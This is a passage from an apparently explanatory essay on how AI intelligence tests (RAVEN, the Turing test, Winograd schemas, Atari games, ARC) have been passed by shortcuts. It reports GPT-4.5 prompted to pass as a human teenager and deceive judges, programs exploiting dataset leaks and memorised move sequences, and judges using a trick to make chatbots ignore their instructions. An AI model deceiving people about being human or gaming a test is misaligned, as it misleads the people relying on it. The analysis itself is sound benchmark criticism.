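*Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Sheng Hu and colleagues, 2021) exposed the flaw by training networks on the eight options alone, without the grid. Guessing would get 12.5% right. A standard image-recognition network got about 72%, and CoPINet, which was designed to compare the options with one another, got about 94%. That was slightly better than the 91% or so CoPINet had scored when given the whole puzzle. People averaged a little over 80% on RAVEN, so CoPINet's original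 score had made it appear to reason better than people.

Hu and colleagues then built a repaired version, I-RAVEN, in which the options no longer cluster around the right answer. In a small version of their method, the software starts with a black triangle and changes the shape to get a black circle. It then changes the shade of both, which adds a white triangle and a white circle. Each shape and each shade now appears twice, so counting features doesn't reveal the answer. Networks that saw only the options fell to about 12% and 14%, close to guessing. CoPINet scored only about 46% when shown the whole puzzle, which suggests that around half of its original score had depended on the flaw. Yaniv Benny and colleagues made another repaired version, RAVEN-FAIR, which creates each new option by altering a randomly chosen earlier one instead of always altering the right answer.

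The repairs removed this shortcut but didn't make the dataset a test of general intelligence. Within a few years, specialised networks scored above 95% on I-RAVEN. They needed the grid to do this, and had presumably learned something about the rules. But they had trained on tens of thousands of puzzles from the same software, while a person can usually start after an example or two. On Chollet's definition, the same score indicates far less intelligence when it takes that much experience to reach.

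### Language models on new items

Language models come closer to what Newell had in mind, because they can read the instructions and aren't built just for matrix puzzles. But their scores on published IQ tests are hard to interpret, because the questions may have been in their training data. For example, OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 in 2025 on the Mensa Norway test, which anyone can take online. Tests with newly written questions avoid this problem.

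Haznitrama and colleagues generated 200 matrices with letters and other characters in place of shapes. Groups of nine people averaged 43% when they chose from eight options and 44% when they had to write the answer themselves. GPT-5 scored 54% with options and 60.5% without them, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% with options but only 38.5% without them. The best models did at least as well as these people, and models have improved since, but nine is a very small sample.

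The models did worse on picture puzzles from RAVEN than on the text puzzles, while people found the picture puzzles much easier. The two sets differed in more than format, so part of the gap may be due to the puzzles themselves. Across the models, scores on the picture puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with average scores on standard AI benchmarks, although in people matrix scores are one of the better single indicators of *g*. Ten models are too few to establish much, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had warned about this kind of mismatch.

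A new C-test avoids several weaknesses of the old one. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) used a language model to generate series from rules in ordinary English, such as the weekdays in reverse order interleaved with the months. He also removed ambiguous items. For example, *a, b, b, c, c* could continue with another *c* if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, or with *d* if every letter after *a* appears twice. Of 151 items, 51 passed all the checks with the main model he used to measure difficulty. An item's difficulty, in bits, reflects how much of a hint that model needs to continue the series and how long it then takes.

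Twelve other models had to give the next five terms of each series, with no credit for a partly correct answer. The strongest, GPT-5.6-sol, had an estimated success rate above two-thirds on items of up to 129 bits and below one-third on those above 190. The estimated rate for OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, was already below one-third at 10 bits. The models tended to fail on series that required many steps of manipulation but little knowledge.

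Hernández-Orallo tested no people, so these results can't be converted into an IQ, and the test had few items at the hardest levels. Still, a list of arithmetic rules like the one in the 2003 Perl program would be useless for most of these series. To continue them, a model must combine knowledge of many subjects with rules that nobody wrote into it for the test. Continuing them correctly is much better evidence of breadth than that program's scores, although it comes from a single kind of task.

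## The Turing test and the Winograd schemas proposed to replace it

An IQ test has a limited number of question formats, and a programmer can find out what they are. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test with no set formats. A judge may ask a hidden person and a hidden machine about anything, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart.

### Why conversation looked like a general test

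Turing adapted his test, which he called the imitation game, from a parlour game in which a judge tries to tell a man from a woman by their written answers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he wrote that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his examples, the judge asks the witness for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Roitblat notes that people took conversation as a sign of intellect, and its open subject matter as a sign of generality. Unlike the builders of a chess program, the builders of a talking machine don't know exactly what it will face, and a judge can follow up a suspicious answer.

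Turing's sample answers show how a witness could seem human without much ability. Asked for a sonnet, the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it waits half a minute and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. People refuse questions and make mistakes, so a machine can do both without giving itself away, and it may even have to hide its ability at arithmetic.

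Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was not the test's pass mark, but contest organisers later used it as one.

### Evasion and persona

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, held conversations by following rules. It could turn a remark such as "I am unhappy" into a question about being unhappy without any knowledge of what unhappiness is. Some users still credited it with human qualities.

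Later programs used the same trick in competitions. In 1991 Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, sponsored the first of a series of annual Turing-test contests. To give the programs a chance, the organisers let each entrant choose a single topic. Joseph Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" for his winning program, so an irrelevant reply could pass for whimsy. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person, and three took one of the human witnesses, an expert on Shakespeare, for a computer.

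Shieber defends the Turing test against Block's memorising machine, but in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) he objected that this contest, by limiting the topic, removed what made the test demanding. The rules also told judges not to use "trickery or guile", although probing for weaknesses is a judge's job. Shieber thought a yearly prize would reward tricks, because nobody was close to passing the real test. He compared the contest to a prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, which would have gone to whoever built the best springs for jumping.

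The program Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa writing in his second language, so judges could attribute its ignorance to his age and its odd sentences to poor English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and then asked about Aaronson's job. At an event in London in 2014, it convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test because it had fooled more than 30% of the judges, a threshold they took from Turing's prediction.

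### GPT-4.5 and the persona prompt

Jones and Bergen ran a much stricter version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 284 people, 126 of them psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 of them paid workers from the website Prolific. Each person was the judge in four rounds and the human witness in four. In each round, the judge chatted with a witness and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, on any topic, then said which one was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained.

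Every language model received instructions to convince the judge that it was human, along with recent news and details of the experiment. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B also received a persona, a 19-year-old introvert who liked video games and internet culture. In this persona, the model was supposed to use slang, leave out full stops and usually write fewer than five words. The instructions also included the line "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to."

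The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the AI system as the human. A judge guessing at random would pick it half the time.

| System | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
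| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed in both groups when it was given the persona, with judges picking it as the human over the real person almost three-quarters of the time. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

Jones and Bergen argue that crediting the people who wrote the prompt instead of the model is a distinction without a difference, because ELIZA's replies also came from its programmer and a model is flexible partly because a prompt can easily change its behaviour. That seems right as far as the model is concerned. Goostman's programmers had to build their boy and his replies, whereas GPT-4.5 played its teenager from about a page of English instructions and could also write code or translate a letter. Nothing in this study suggests that a narrow system could have done as well, and the one narrow system tested,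 ELIZA, lost more than three-quarters of its games.

The persona effect is a much more serious problem for the test. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both prompts, yet its score doubled with the persona prompt. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA, a far less capable system. A measure of intelligence shouldn't give such results. Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, but they argue that a model can't win by simple tricks alone, because in every game it has to seem more human than an actual person. However, a model can win that comparison through style if that is mainly what judges go by.

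The judges' behaviour suggests that many of them did. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a known trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions. Some thought ELIZA was human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. Lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so the Shakespeare expert of 1991 would still be at a disadvantage.

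The second group of participants served as a replication of the first, but independent repetitions of the three-party test with newer models are hard to find. Most other evidence comes from an easier version, in which the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is a person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises one such experiment, in which judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. *Who are you?* describes a much larger online game with two-minute chats, in which more than 1.5 million players correctly guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot 68% of the time, and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. So GPT-4.5's 73% is a solid result for short chats with untrained judges, though experts with an hour might well judge more accurately.

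### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, wanted a test that didn't depend on judges. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known one, a trophy won't go into a brown suitcase "because it is too large", and "it" means the trophy. "It" means the suitcase if "large" is changed to "small". People can tell which is meant without effort, apparently because they know that big things don't fit into small ones.

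The pairing blocks many shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will answer "suitcase" both times and be right exactly once. Any other rule that ignores the changed word will also give the same answer twice and score 50%, which is what a program would average by guessing.

Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out further rules in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), which were meant to make word statistics useless as well. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of sentences the rules exclude. In one, women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, and "they" must be the women because pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a program could get the answer by counting words, without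 knowing anything about overtaking. The designers called a schema that couldn't be solved this way "Google-proof".

Such sentences were hard to write. Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour, and discarded many that sounded unnatural. The standard set has only 273 sentences.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, also record the warnings they received. Hofstadter had predicted in 1979 that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, but he was more careful this time. He wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one narrow kind of ambiguity, but no understanding. No program could yet solve the schemas, so he can't have been raising his standard in response to a success. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student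 with enough resources could crack the problem, as Vid Kocijan, the survey's first author, later did.

### From guessing to 90%

The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. The six entrants faced 60 pronoun questions taken from published texts, which were easier to collect than true schemas. The best entrant answered 58% correctly. Most of the others had given their programs the specific facts needed for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new questions.

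Language models soon did much better, and they didn't need anyone to write down facts about the objects in the sentences. A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is, so a researcher can replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and take the more probable version as the model's answer. If the model assigns a higher probability to "because the trophy is too large" than to "because the suitcase is too large", its answer is the trophy.

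In 2018 a system of hand-written rules and web searches scored 57.1% on the standard set of Winograd schemas, and one of the first language-model methods scored 63.7%. By May 2019, Kocijan's team had reached 72.5% with Google's BERT, after training it further on pronoun questions. That November, a team at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, Facebook's refined version of BERT. People score between about 92% and 97% in most studies.

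Some of the schemas were easier than their authors had realised. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and "it" has to be either repaired or removed. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so a system can work out what "it" refers to from word associations alone. A 2018 study by Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 sentences of this kind, or 13.6% of the set. The questions themselves also appeared in web text. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a count that found 58.2% of the original schemas in RedPajama, a public collection of training text.

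### Filtering questions against a model

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) at the Allen Institute suspected that scores on the Winograd schemas were rising faster than models' common sense. They therefore built *WinoGrande*, a much larger set of questions, and used a language model to find questions whose wording gave away the answer.

They paid online workers $0.40 for each pair of sentences. To stop the workers from repeating themselves, they had them include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Three other workers then checked each question, and about 53,000 of 77,000 survived. The filtering method, called AfLite, went as follows:

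1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then throw those questions away.
2. Use the trained model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict the right option from the embedding. Have it predict the answers to all the others. Do this 64 times, with a new random selection each time.
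4. Score each question by the share of those predictions that were right.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 75%.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the questions that are left, until a round deletes fewer than 500 or too few remain to train on.

In the first round, a typical question is left out of the training selection about 50 times out of 64. If the classifiers answer it correctly 45 of those times, it scores 90% and will probably be removed.

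In one deleted pair of sentences, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. The pleasant word goes with the object he likes, and the unpleasant word with the one he ignores. No single word reveals the answer, so a person checking for word associations could easily miss the pattern.

The filter left 12,282 questions. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the hidden test set after training on about 41,000 questions, including many that the filter had rejected, while people scored 94.0%. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that models of the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. By 2021, a larger model had reached about 91%, helped by training on other common-sense datasets. Training on WinoGrande had also hastened the end of the original test by helping RoBERTa score 90.1% on it.

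Filtering against a model can also remove good questions. If RoBERTa reached an answer by something like understanding, that answer could show up in the embedding too, and the filter would delete the question just as it would delete one with a shortcut. The remaining questions are harder for RoBERTa, but that doesn't necessarily make them a better test of common sense. A 2021 paper on the method raises a related concern in its title, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

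The filter also often deleted one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions had no twin and so lacked the protection that pairing gave. They also found badly written questions, such as one that asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square after mentioning "square tablecloths".

### Scoring in pairs

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving a point only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right. Under this rule, a program that always picks the nearest noun scores zero instead of 50%, and random guessing scores 25%.

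They also tested for leaks by removing parts of the sentences. In one version they removed both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". Neither version contains enough information to choose between a trophy and a suitcase, so a model should do no better than guess. The table shows how RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande, did on the questions that have a twin.

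| What the model saw | Original schemas, single | Original schemas, pairs | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Nouns removed | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The original schemas clearly contained unintended clues to the answers, since the model got 40% of pairs right with the nouns removed. WinoGrande contained far fewer, which suggests that its filter had removed some of them.

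Elazar and colleagues then tested models that had no training on Winograd questions. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and asked the model to complete phrases such as "the trophy is too ..." with either "large" or "small". The best model got 57.6% of the original pairs right but only 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs. A score below the 25% expected from guessing probably means that the model tended to prefer the same word in both sentences, whichever noun it saw. Elazar and colleagues trusted the WinoGrande result more because of the leaks in the original schemas. They concluded that the models had learned most of their apparent common sense from training on questions like those in the test.

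### Where scores stand now

OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 on WinoGrande in 2023, and developers of leading models now seldom report a score on it. Humans score 94%, so there isn't much room left above human performance. The *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) reports that two people who answered every question in a careful translation scored 95% and 92%. One found 22 questions undecidable and the other 106, but only eight questions were in both groups.

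Models that score near the maximum still make a few errors that faulty items don't explain. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed faulty items from a sample of the original schemas and gave the remaining 195 to the leading models of January 2025. Most of those models got one simple item wrong. In it, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". The correct referent of "it" is the coffee.

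### Shortcuts or understanding

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) says that the Winograd schemas, like the Turing test, had weaknesses a system could exploit without the intelligence they were meant to reveal. Kocijan and colleagues largely agree, and say it was a mistake to assume that machines must use common sense to resolve the schemas' pronouns just because people do. As of 2022, models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for the choice.

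But the known leaks don't account for the whole score. When Elazar and colleagues left out the 37 sentences that word association can solve, RoBERTa's score fell only from 89.7% to 89.5%. The model got 79% of pairs right with the nouns and 40% without them, so in many cases it must have used the relation between the nouns, such as the trophy and the suitcase. Some of what it learned also carried over to other tasks. After training on WinoGrande alone, it scored 84.4% on COPA, a set of two-option questions about causes and effects, where guessing gets 50%.

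Later tests also gave mixed results. Gevers and colleagues reworded WinoGrande's sentences so that the blank came last, and every model they tested did worse. Meta's LLaMA 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. Memorised questions made very little difference. The drop suggests that the models had relied on shortcuts, though some of it may come from the scoring, which the rewording also changed. The original method compares the probability of the same closing words after each option, while the new one compares the probabilities of the options themselves, which puts long or unusual words at a disadvantage.

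The most likely explanation is that the models of 2019 had learned some of the relevant knowledge and used it alongside shortcuts, and that their scores made this knowledge look much broader than it was. The version of RoBERTa that the Allen Institute trained could choose between two nouns but could not hold a conversation or follow an instruction. This narrow system came close to human performance on a test that its designers had hoped would require intelligence.

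General models have since become much better at common sense, but the evidence for this comes from other tests. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight model versions on common-sense questions in March of that year. GPT-4o, a successor to the model that got 87.5% on WinoGrande, scored 39.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3%. It would have been hard to predict either the older model's failures or the newer one's improvement from a WinoGrande score.

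Kocijan and colleagues doubt that a large set of small questions of one kind can test common sense adequately. They suggest having a system read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words, carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions, or respond to a person who probes how much it has understood. These tests would be harder to score automatically. The last is close to the conversation that Turing proposed, except that the judge would assess whether the system understands instead of trying to tell whether it is human.

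## Atari games as a test of general agents

A developer preparing for a chess match or a set of Winograd schemas has to handle only one kind of task. An obvious remedy is a test suite, a collection of benchmarks reported together or combined into one score. One of the most widely used suites consists of video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, presented software that lets an agent, a program that chooses actions, play dozens of Atari games. They chose these games to test "general competency" for three reasons: the games are varied, they are interesting enough to resemble problems an agent might face in practice, and game companies wrote them for people, so AI researchers couldn't shape them to suit their own methods.

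The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) presents every game the same way. The agent receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and any change in the score. It then chooses one of 18 actions, which are nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. Nobody tells it the rules or which shape on the screen it controls.

Bellemare and colleagues also proposed that developers tune their methods on a few games and then test them, ideally only once, on games they hadn't used. They tuned their own methods on five games and tested them on 50 others drawn at random. One method, which picked out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the 50. The researchers described competence across Atari games as an achievable stepping stone towards general competency, a more modest claim than Hofstadter's about chess.

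### Learning from the score

Most Atari agents use reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and learning from the rewards that follow, in this case points. This is difficult because an action may earn points only much later, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions earned them.

DeepMind's agent DQN, short for deep Q-network, first appeared in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN trains a neural network to predict, from the pixels of the last few screens, how many points will follow each possible action, with later points counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally takes a random one.

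Suppose the network predicts 5 points for firing. The agent fires and wins 1 point, and the network's highest prediction for any action on the next screen is 6. If points lose a tenth of their value with each step, the better-informed estimate for firing is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so training moves the prediction from 5 towards 6.4. Over millions of corrections, the predictions for early actions come to reflect the rewards they eventually lead to. DQN also stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN's performance deteriorated severely without this sampling.

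According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind tested the first version on seven games. The program beat an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but fell far short at Seaquest, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The 2015 version reached human level on a large share of a longer list of games.

DeepMind used the same network design and learning method for every game but trained a new network for each one. The network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. DQN was therefore general in the same limited sense as AlphaZero.

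### Passing the human baseline on 57 games

To compare games, DeepMind put scores on a scale where random play gets 0% and a professional games tester gets 100%. The formula is

**100 × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)**

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first agent to score above 100%, the human score, on all 57 games in the standard set. Its results also show why an average on this scale can mislead. MuZero, another DeepMind agent, had a higher average than Agent57 (5,662% against 4,766%), although it passed the human score on only 51 games. Some games can raise the average far more than others. MuZero got 27,469% in Beam Rider, but even a perfect player would get only 108% in Skiing, where the random score is −17,098.1, the human score −4,336.9 and the best possible score −3,272.

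Skiing was hard for earlier agents because the reward comes only at the end, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. Other games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, may require hundreds of actions before the first point. Agent57 gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and learns 32 strategies that differ in the size of the bonus and in how much they discount later rewards. If a reward keeps 99% of its value for each step of delay, one that is 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value. If it keeps 99.99%, it counts for about 90%. A controller tries the strategies and favours those that score best in the current game. In Skiing, it soon chose strategies that discount later rewards only slightly, but using such a small discount for every game made learning unstable.

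Agent57 needed an enormous amount of play. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues later achieved the same result with about one two-hundredth as much, in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). The human volunteers in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes before the researchers measured their scores. The table converts frames (screen images) into playing time at 60 frames a second.

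| Player | Frames per game | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the study by Blüml and colleagues | 36,000 to 54,000 | 10 to 15 minutes |
| DQN, 2015 version | 200 million | 38 days |
| Agent57, to pass the human score on 51 games | 5 billion | 2.6 years |
| Agent57, to pass it on all 57 | 78 billion | 41 years |
| The 2022 agent, to pass it on all 57 | 390 million | 75 days |

The comparison favors people, who already know what ladders and keys are for, and the volunteers were not the same people as the professional tester whose scores set the 100% mark. But a gap this large still matters if intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet defines it. By that definition, the 2022 agent was a real advance, even though it passed the same 57 baselines. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores may understate what people can achieve and that agents were still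 far from optimal play in some games.

### The Brute and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In the original Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), each game started in the same state, and the same joystick moves always had the same result. An agent could therefore do well by memorising a sequence of moves.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used a program called the Brute to demonstrate the problem in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The Brute records every sequence of moves it has tried, repeats the best one, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. By that measure the suite was hackable, because the leading program did not need to react to what was on the screen.

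Their fix, called sticky actions, makes the game repeat the agent's previous action with a 25% chance at each step instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised plan contains ten changes of action, the chance that all ten happen on time is 0.75^10, or about 6%. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for a late move. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training.

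| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, but once the researchers added sticky actions, it scored lower than DQN on all five games. DQN's scores barely changed, so they can't have depended much on memorised sequences. In 2015, DeepMind had already started each test game with a random number of idle moves as a precaution, but methods like the Brute still did well because everything after the start remained predictable.

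### The dispute over Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump across platforms, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a key before scoring any points. Random moves almost never reach the key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN scored zero after 200 million frames.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet et al., 2019) reported a score of more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. The algorithm keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one by loading a saved game state, and explores from there. Once it finds a high-scoring route, it trains a network to imitate that route under random disturbances, so that the network learns to recover from them.

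From the start, the ALE had included commands for saving and restoring a game to support research on planning, so Go-Explore broke no rule by using them. But a person playing on a console can't return to an exact earlier moment. Machado and colleagues had also recommended sticky actions for both training and testing, while Go-Explore searched in a deterministic version of the game and dealt with randomness afterwards.

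DeepMind's researchers, who were building rival agents, objected to how much human knowledge had been built into Go-Explore. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues listed it among methods that "side-step the exploration problem" through handcrafted features, knowledge of the game or privileged training. Kapturowski and colleagues said that a later version, which also did well across the suite, relied on a method of simplifying the screen that was "highly specific to Atari". Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out that developers in many other fields, such as robotics, already train their systems in simulators.

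That is a good defence of Go-Explore as a way to solve hard problems, but weaker evidence of how well the agent could explore an unfamiliar game by itself. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave the program extra knowledge of Montezuma's Revenge, its average score rose to over 650,000, about 15 times the result without that knowledge.

### Small changes to familiar games

Sticky actions make a game less predictable but don't change its rules or appearance. Blüml and colleagues changed the games themselves, mostly in ways that made them easier. In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height by watching only the paddle. To remove this shortcut, they made the paddle stay still after returning the ball. They also stopped the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, and removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo.

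Researchers tested agents on altered versions of 15 Atari games after training them on the originals for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The agents got no further training on the altered versions. About 130 people also played, each on one game and its altered version. People scored higher on the altered version of 13 games, slightly lower on Bank Heist and clearly lower on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA, which lost the least overall of the pixel-based agents, still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

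The researchers chose these 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figures overstate how often a typical change would cause a failure. On a broader set of alterations, IMPALA stayed above the expert human score on average. People also had 15 minutes with each altered game and could keep learning as they played. Still, an agent that had learned to play the way people do should not lose half its performance when the game becomes easier.

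Some agents in the study received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance, so poor vision explains only part of the problem.

Several of the same researchers have since rewritten more than 45 Atari games so that others can alter them easily. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (*JAXtari*, 2026) trained agents on 15 of these games and tested them on altered versions. Scores fell on most of the alterations, including simplifications, and in several games, changing only how objects looked was enough to lower them. They conclude that the ALE is "far from being solved" despite superhuman average scores. However, they used only one standard learning method, and they note that some alterations change the best strategy, so a lower score on those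 doesn't necessarily mean the agent had learned a shortcut. Neither study tested Agent57, so it is unclear how well it would do on altered games.

### General methods and general models

Atari research produced far more reusable work than the race to beat Kasparov did. MuZero, for example, used one learning method for Atari, Go, chess and shogi, and Agent57 handled 57 quite different games with the same settings. The Atari suite succeeded if its goal was to encourage methods that don't need redesigning for each task.

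Some later systems also played many games with one set of weights, the numbers a network learns in training. In 2022, Google's Multi-Game Decision Transformer played up to 46 Atari games at close to human level after training on recordings of other agents. This removes the objection that each game needed its own network. But the network had seen most of those games in training, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

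Today's general models can attempt a game from written instructions. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept both text and images on 20 Atari games. They connected the models to the games through a harness, software that gives a model its task, stores its notes and passes on its actions. The harness supplied instructions for each game, showed recent frames and paused the game while the model chose its next one to ten actions. Each model played every game ten times, for 30 seconds of game time.

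Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the general models, and random play was consistently near the bottom. Fu and colleagues also had agents trained for a single game for 16 of the games, and these agents came first on 14 of them. The general models had particular trouble with movement. On multiple-choice questions about short sequences of play, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question about what was on the screen, but only 60% to 69% of those about which way things were moving. Fu and colleagues did not test the newest models, which may do better.

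Scores also depend heavily on whether the game pauses while the model thinks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a test with 100 computer-generated minigames, none of them from Atari. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.0% of them when the game paused, but only 9.0% in real time. When leading general models were allowed to write code, they dealt with the time limit by writing narrow programs to play for them.

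An Atari leaderboard can thus rank a network that plays only Breakout above a model with a far wider range of abilities, because the network is better at Breakout.

### A fixed list of games

The five-game rule would have made it somewhat harder for developers to fit their methods to the suite, but Machado and colleagues found that researchers applied it inconsistently. Some chose their settings using all the games, and others adjusted them for each game. Agent57 used the same settings throughout, but its developers knew which games earlier agents had failed at, and they measured each improvement on ten difficult games, including Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge.

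This is a sensible way to find out what a method lacks. But success on all 57 games is weaker evidence that the agent could play a 58th than it appears, because the developers had already seen the difficulties and built parts to handle them. The games therefore fail Chollet's stricter standard, which requires tasks to be new to the agent's developers as well. A program that recognised each game and loaded the network trained for it could achieve even a perfect score on all 57.

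A year before the ALE paper, *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed a suite with no fixed list of games. A computer would generate games from a language for describing rules, choosing simple games more often than complicated ones. Each agent would have limited time to learn a game and then play it for a score. The estimate of an agent's ability would become more accurate as it played more games. Developers could study the language, but they couldn't train a network in advance for every game it might produce.

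The language would still limit the test to the kinds of games its designers thought to include, and Schaul and colleagues accept that any such restriction makes a test less general. Bellemare and colleagues thought related mathematical proposals needed much more work before they could rival a large collection of games made for people. People can also design new tasks and keep some secret, as Chollet did with the ARC grids and his foundation later did with the ARC-AGI-3 games.

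## The ARC-AGI grid puzzles

In 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning, Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. He tried to rule out the methods that had worked on earlier tests. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practising one rule shouldn't help with the next. He made most of the puzzles by hand, because anyone who reverse-engineers a program that generates puzzles can solve every puzzle it produces. He also kept 200 of the puzzles secret.

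The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, calls this set ARC-AGI-1. In 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but more complicated rules.

### A small puzzle

Each puzzle shows pairs of grids, usually about three. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this made-up example, dots are black squares, R is red and G is green.

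```
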